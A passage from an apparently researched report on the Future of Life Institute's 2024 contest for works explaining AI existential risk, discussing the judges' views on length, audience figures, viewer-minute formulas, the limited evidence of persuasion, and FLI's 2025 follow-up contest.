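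Liang called the animation and cinematography powerful and provocative, and the video as a whole informative and thought-provoking. But Liang found some chapters much better than others and thought the voice-over sometimes jumped between concepts. The occasional first-person passages seemed to distract from the narrative.

### How long should an explanation be?

Both judges thought Bradley's video, which runs for over 34 minutes, was too long. Erkers would have preferred 7 to 12 minutes. Liang lowered its accessibility score because of the length and thought Bradley could cut it to 10 to 15 minutes without necessarily losing the most substantive material.

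The *Lethal Intelligence Guide (Part 1)* is more than twice as long, at about 80 minutes. It is an animated film about existential risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work about as well as people. One anonymous person wrote, produced, narrated and edited it, starting before the contest opened. The maker calls it a "comprehensive crash course" for non-experts on the Future of Life Institute's page, and wants existential risk to become a dinner-time conversation in every household.

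Eddy Altmann struggled to stay engaged for the whole film and thought it was too long for its style of animation and voice-over. Altmann suggested splitting it into a series and making it more emotive. Watson called it a long labour of love and thought its production was quite good in general but not quite good enough for a feature film.

Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates and volunteers for the campaign group PauseAI, was more enthusiastic. Shapira's show notes recommend the guide as "the ultimate introduction to AI x-risk", which is close to the guide's own subtitle. But people who follow long debates about AI doom are probably much more patient than the general public, the film's intended audience.

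An 80-minute film could still start a conversation at dinner if one family member had watched it and could explain it to the others. That person would need to understand the argument well enough to answer questions, and a long film might prepare them better than a short one. A filmmaker who wants to reach the whole family directly should make a much shorter film.

Erkers was delighted that Raffloer and Reslink had needed "only 9 minutes", but had trouble imagining anyone watching even that much. A short video can still be dull, and it has less time to give reasons. If Raffloer and Reslink divided their time equally among the history of AI, their three kinds of scenario, alignment and the call to action, each of the six parts would get 90 seconds. That is enough time to state the five premises about Messi, but not to defend them.

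Length does not seem to have decided the prizes. The nine-minute video and the two long ones all received honourable mentions. Dr Waku's interview won $10,000 even though Altmann, who called it incredibly detailed and informative, thought a series of short videos would probably be much more effective.

Altmann gave the same advice about the *Lethal Intelligence Guide*. A series would let people watch a few minutes at a time, but many would see only one episode. The argument depends on several premises, so someone who saw an episode about Messi's indifference to people but missed the one about control would naturally ask why nobody switched Messi off. Each episode would need to answer the most obvious objection at least briefly, even if another episode answered it in full.

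## Who saw the works, and is there evidence that they had an effect?

Most of the evidence about the twelve works concerns the judges' approval, rather than the size of the audience or the effect on it. Each of these needs separate evidence, because a work can impress judges without finding an audience, or reach many people without changing what they believe. When the judges called a video too long or a poster series easy to share, they were predicting how the public would respond. They had little evidence for these predictions, because the rules kept every entry private until the results came out.

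### What the judges' comments can show

Without the judges' scores, readers cannot tell whether *Beyond Control* narrowly missed a prize or finished well behind the winners. The two comments that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) printed on each work are a poor substitute, partly because different judges commented on different works. All four of Justin Liang's comments are on honourable mentions, for example, while all of Sofia Pires's are on winners. If the comments on one group of works seem harsher, the works may be weaker or FLI may have quoted stricter judges. FLI also shortened some comments, and dots mark a cut in eight of the 24. In Pires's comment on *The Great Plan*, the cut falls between general praise for the idea and a list of the risks it covers, so the missing words could be more praise or a serious complaint.

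The comments are much more useful for finding faults in a work than for judging whether it would persuade a sceptic. If Pires lost track of who was speaking in *ZARA MARS*, some students probably will too. But Ben Cumming works for FLI, and Alexis Harrell and Elise Racine both taught AI governance, so none of the three was new to the argument.

FLI had suggested that entrants test a prototype on their intended audience. None of the makers mentions doing this in their summary on the contest page, but FLI had asked for summaries of only two or three sentences.

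### How many people saw the works?

The contest page gives no audience figures, and searches found none for *The Great Plan*, *ZARA MARS*, the *Lethal Intelligence Guide (Part 1)* or *This Is Not A Game*. This does not show that nobody saw them. Even a count of website visits could understate the audience, since a teacher could open *ZARA MARS* once and read it with thirty students.

Liron Shapira recommended the *Lethal Intelligence Guide*, which is a sign of some interest outside the contest. The notice in FAD Magazine announced the opening of the contest, before there were any winners, so it isn't evidence of interest in the works.

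FLI promised to share all the honoured works on social media and with its own audience. Its newsletter has more than 70,000 subscribers, but many of them must already know about the dangers of AI, and the contest was meant for people who didn't. *Writing Doom* also got its own FLI podcast episode, *Suzy Shepherd on Imagining Superintelligence and "Writing Doom"* (2024), two weeks after the results.

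Entrants had to host their own works online, so a link on the contest page could stop working even though FLI intends to keep the page up. FLI also took a permanent licence to host the works, so it could put any that disappeared back online.

*Writing Doom* gives some idea of how large an audience a work from the contest could reach. It appeared on YouTube on 24 October 2024 (Pluimers, blog post *Writing Doom*, 2025). By mid-September 2025 it had 507,000 views, according to William Kiely's comment on *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (Abramovitch and Austin, 2025).

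*We're Not Ready for Superintelligence* (2025), a video presented by Aric Floyd, had a far larger audience. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, released it on 9 July 2025. It tells the story of AI 2027, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. In March 2026, Messinger and Floyd reported in *New Video* that the 2025 video had recently passed 10 million views.

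The video's makers had expected between 15,000 and 50,000 views, as Messinger (2025) recalls in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos*. By December 2025 it had 8.9 million, nearly 180 times the top of that range. Their error is a reason to treat the contest judges' predictions with some caution too.

The video's viewing figures are also a test of the judges' advice about length. By December, people had watched it for about 1.4 million hours, or a little over nine minutes per view. That average was 29% of the video, which implies a running time of about 33 minutes. Troy Bradley's *What Comes After the Human Era?*, which both judges thought too long, is only slightly longer. Millions of people still started Floyd's video, but the average view was within the 7 to 12 minutes that Beatrice Erkers had recommended to Bradley.

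Bradley could not have expected a similar audience just by making a video of similar length. Messinger estimated that Floyd's video cost about $160,000, including staff time. The team hired a professional crew, announced the video in a newsletter sent to 500,000 people, and kept testing new titles and thumbnails after the release. Messinger also suspects that AI 2027 attracts viewers no matter who covers it, since a BBC video about the scenario did unusually well.

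A few successes can account for most of the views in this field. Michaël Trazzi, who makes videos about AI safety, estimated that three videos about autonomous weapons and nuclear war brought in about 12 million of the 17 million views on FLI's own YouTube channel. The audience for *Writing Doom* is therefore a poor guide to the audience for, say, Ramiro Castro's video about Messi.

### Are longer viewings worth more?

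A view can last ten seconds or an hour. Abramovitch and Austin tried to allow for this by calculating how much useful viewing a video produces:

quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Qa is the quality of the audience. An average person counts as 1, and someone with more influence or resources counts for more. Qf is how well the video conveys an important message, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, a well-known explainer of AI safety. Qm runs from −1 to 1 and measures how far the message matches what the evaluator wants viewers to hear. Dividing the total by the cost measures value for money.

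Kiely did the first part of this calculation for *Writing Doom*. If the average viewer watched a third of the 27-minute film, its 507,000 views produced about 4.6 million viewer-minutes. That is 228 per dollar of Shepherd's $20,000 prize, though Kiely did not know whether the prize had covered the cost of making the film.

The formula favours long videos. If viewers watched a third of each, one view of the 80-minute *Lethal Intelligence Guide* would count for about nine times as much as one view of Raffloer and Reslink's nine-minute video. But people usually watch a smaller share of a long video. On average, viewers watched 12% of Trazzi's most viewed podcasts, compared with about 40% of a good 12-minute video. At those rates, someone would watch less than ten minutes of the guide and almost four minutes of the shorter video, so a view of the guide would count for less than three times as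 much.

Jeff Kaufman, another commenter, doubted that even those minutes were equally valuable. A good explainer puts the most important points first, so Kaufman would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour. Abramovitch was unsure about that choice, but would prefer the hour if 5 or 6 million people watched it. Abramovitch also argued that people rarely act on a video that lasts less than a minute.

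Both views are plausible because they concern different effects. People can learn in two minutes that some scientists fear extinction from AI, but two minutes probably won't make anyone change career.

The quality scores are even harder to settle. Abramovitch gave Trazzi's YouTube channel a combined score of 0.2, while Trazzi estimated 2.7, more than 13 times as high. A similar disagreement about one of the contest videos could easily matter more than its view count. The formula would also need changing for the works that are not videos, since a player makes decisions during a minute of *Ctrl+Cmd* and a viewer may take in a poster in five seconds.

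### Did anyone change their mind?

Martin Percy pointed out in the same discussion that YouTube gives creators no data on whether viewers understood a video, changed their beliefs or behaved differently. Messinger wrote that the 80,000 Hours team, despite millions of views, also lacked good data on who was watching and whether the videos changed what people did. Messinger thought an hour of watching might be worth anywhere from a third to a three-hundredth as much as an hour spent reading the organisation's website.

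Comments show some of what viewers took from a film, but commenters are not typical viewers. Pluimers quotes eleven comments on *Writing Doom* that seemed interesting. One is by someone who had worked on machine learning for years, another is by a student of the subject, and a third recommends Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. These viewers already knew the ideas and enjoyed seeing them put well. A viewer can also accept much of the argument without feeling any urgency. Pluimers liked the film and listed several reasons why people might fail to control a superintelligence, but did not expect to live to see one.

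The Existential Risk Observatory, which informs the public about existential risk, surveyed people who had seen its media work to estimate how many had changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk. Its founder, who comments as Otto, reported that 22% had on average and that the change persisted. Most of this work was in traditional media, such as newspaper articles, though the organisation also used the method on some YouTube videos. The result is therefore more relevant to the contest's explanatory videos than to its games or graphic novel.

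The 22% is encouraging for anyone who worries that the subject is too strange for the public, but it comes from an organisation assessing its own work. It also shouldn't be applied to every view of *Writing Doom*, because some viewers left early, some watched twice, and some already believed that AI could cause extinction. Otto estimated that the Observatory had changed 1.8 million minds. At a rate of 22%, that would require more than 8 million people to have read or watched its work. The audience estimates come mostly from circulation figures, which include the many people who buy a newspaper but never read a particular article in it, and Otto acknowledged that the estimates may be too high.

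A fair test of one of the twelve works would compare people who had seen it with similar people who had not. For example, a researcher could randomly assign people to watch either Castro's video or an unrelated cartoon, then ask both groups about AI a month later. Random assignment matters because people who choose to watch a video about superintelligence probably differ from those who don't.

A video by the YouTube channel Siliconversations urged viewers to email their political representatives about AI. About 80,000 views reportedly led to 2,000 emails, or one for every 40 views. A collaboration with Rational Animations, a much bigger channel, led to fewer emails. The most likely explanation is that the Siliconversations video was entirely about sending the email. Some of the senders must have been worried about AI already, but the video still seems to have prompted them to act.

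Raffloer and Reslink could collect the same kind of evidence, since their video ends with links to groups concerned with alignment. Clicks on those links would be better evidence of the video's effect than views. There would be no similar evidence for *The Great Plan* if its readers simply become more suspicious of plans they aren't allowed to question.

Opinion polls are not precise enough to detect the effect of a single film. Even if every view of *Writing Doom* had persuaded a different American adult, that would be only about 0.2% of American adults. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April on research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety. The research found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, below job losses and harm to human relationships. This shows how much persuading FLI still has to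 do, but not that the contest failed.

Even if public opinion changed, that would not show that the contest had caused it. The Inquirer described a surge of discontent with AI companies on both the left and the right, and FLI's Cumming noted that Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders were now on the same side. People have many reasons to dislike AI companies, most of them unrelated to the contest.

### What came next

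Shepherd has since made another short film about AI, *Seat at the Table*. In her post about it, she describes a girl who visits her father's AI company and imagines its flagship system as a polite, precocious child. She finds it hard to gauge a film's effect, especially on people who know little about AI, so she asked readers to show the film to such people and report back. Similar reports about *Writing Doom* had been extremely helpful.

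Shepherd also thinks that stories about AI, including her own, tend to be so gloomy that they discourage people from acting. Her next project is meant to make preventing a disaster look exciting.

FLI ran another creative contest in 2025 to promote *Keep The Future Human*, an essay by its executive director, Anthony Aguirre. The essay argues for preventing the development of superintelligence and of AI with human-level general abilities. Keep The Future Human's *Creative Contest* lists five grand prizes of $10,000, ten runner-up prizes of $5,000 and up to five special prizes of $2,500. FLI accepted entries from 1 to 30 November and planned to announce the results in mid-December. Searches found no list of winners.

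The rules pointed entrants to the 2024 contest page only for examples of a "featured image", the picture that advertises a work. This is a later use of the 2024 works, though a very modest one.

FLI gave much more attention to finding an audience this time. It invited entrants to submit a distribution plan, considered the plan's strength in judging, and offered grants of $500 or more to carry out the best plans. It also warned that a broad audience is much harder to reach than a specific one. Several of the 2024 makers, including Castro, Dr Waku and Karl von Wendt, had aimed at the general public.

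No entry could take more than 20 minutes to enjoy, which would have ruled out Bradley's video, the *Lethal Intelligence Guide* and even *Writing Doom*. But Keep The Future Human also suggested an illustrated version of the essay and a game in which players manage a society as it develops superintelligence, so makers of something like *ZARA MARS* or *Ctrl+Cmd* would still have been welcome.

The judges also changed, from a mostly external panel to Aguirre and colleagues at FLI. Scientific accuracy was no longer a separate criterion. Instead, entrants had to show that they understood the essay and help motivate real-world action. An entry that explained the dangers well but left people unsure whether to support Aguirre's proposal could have done well in 2024, but would have had a harder time in 2025.
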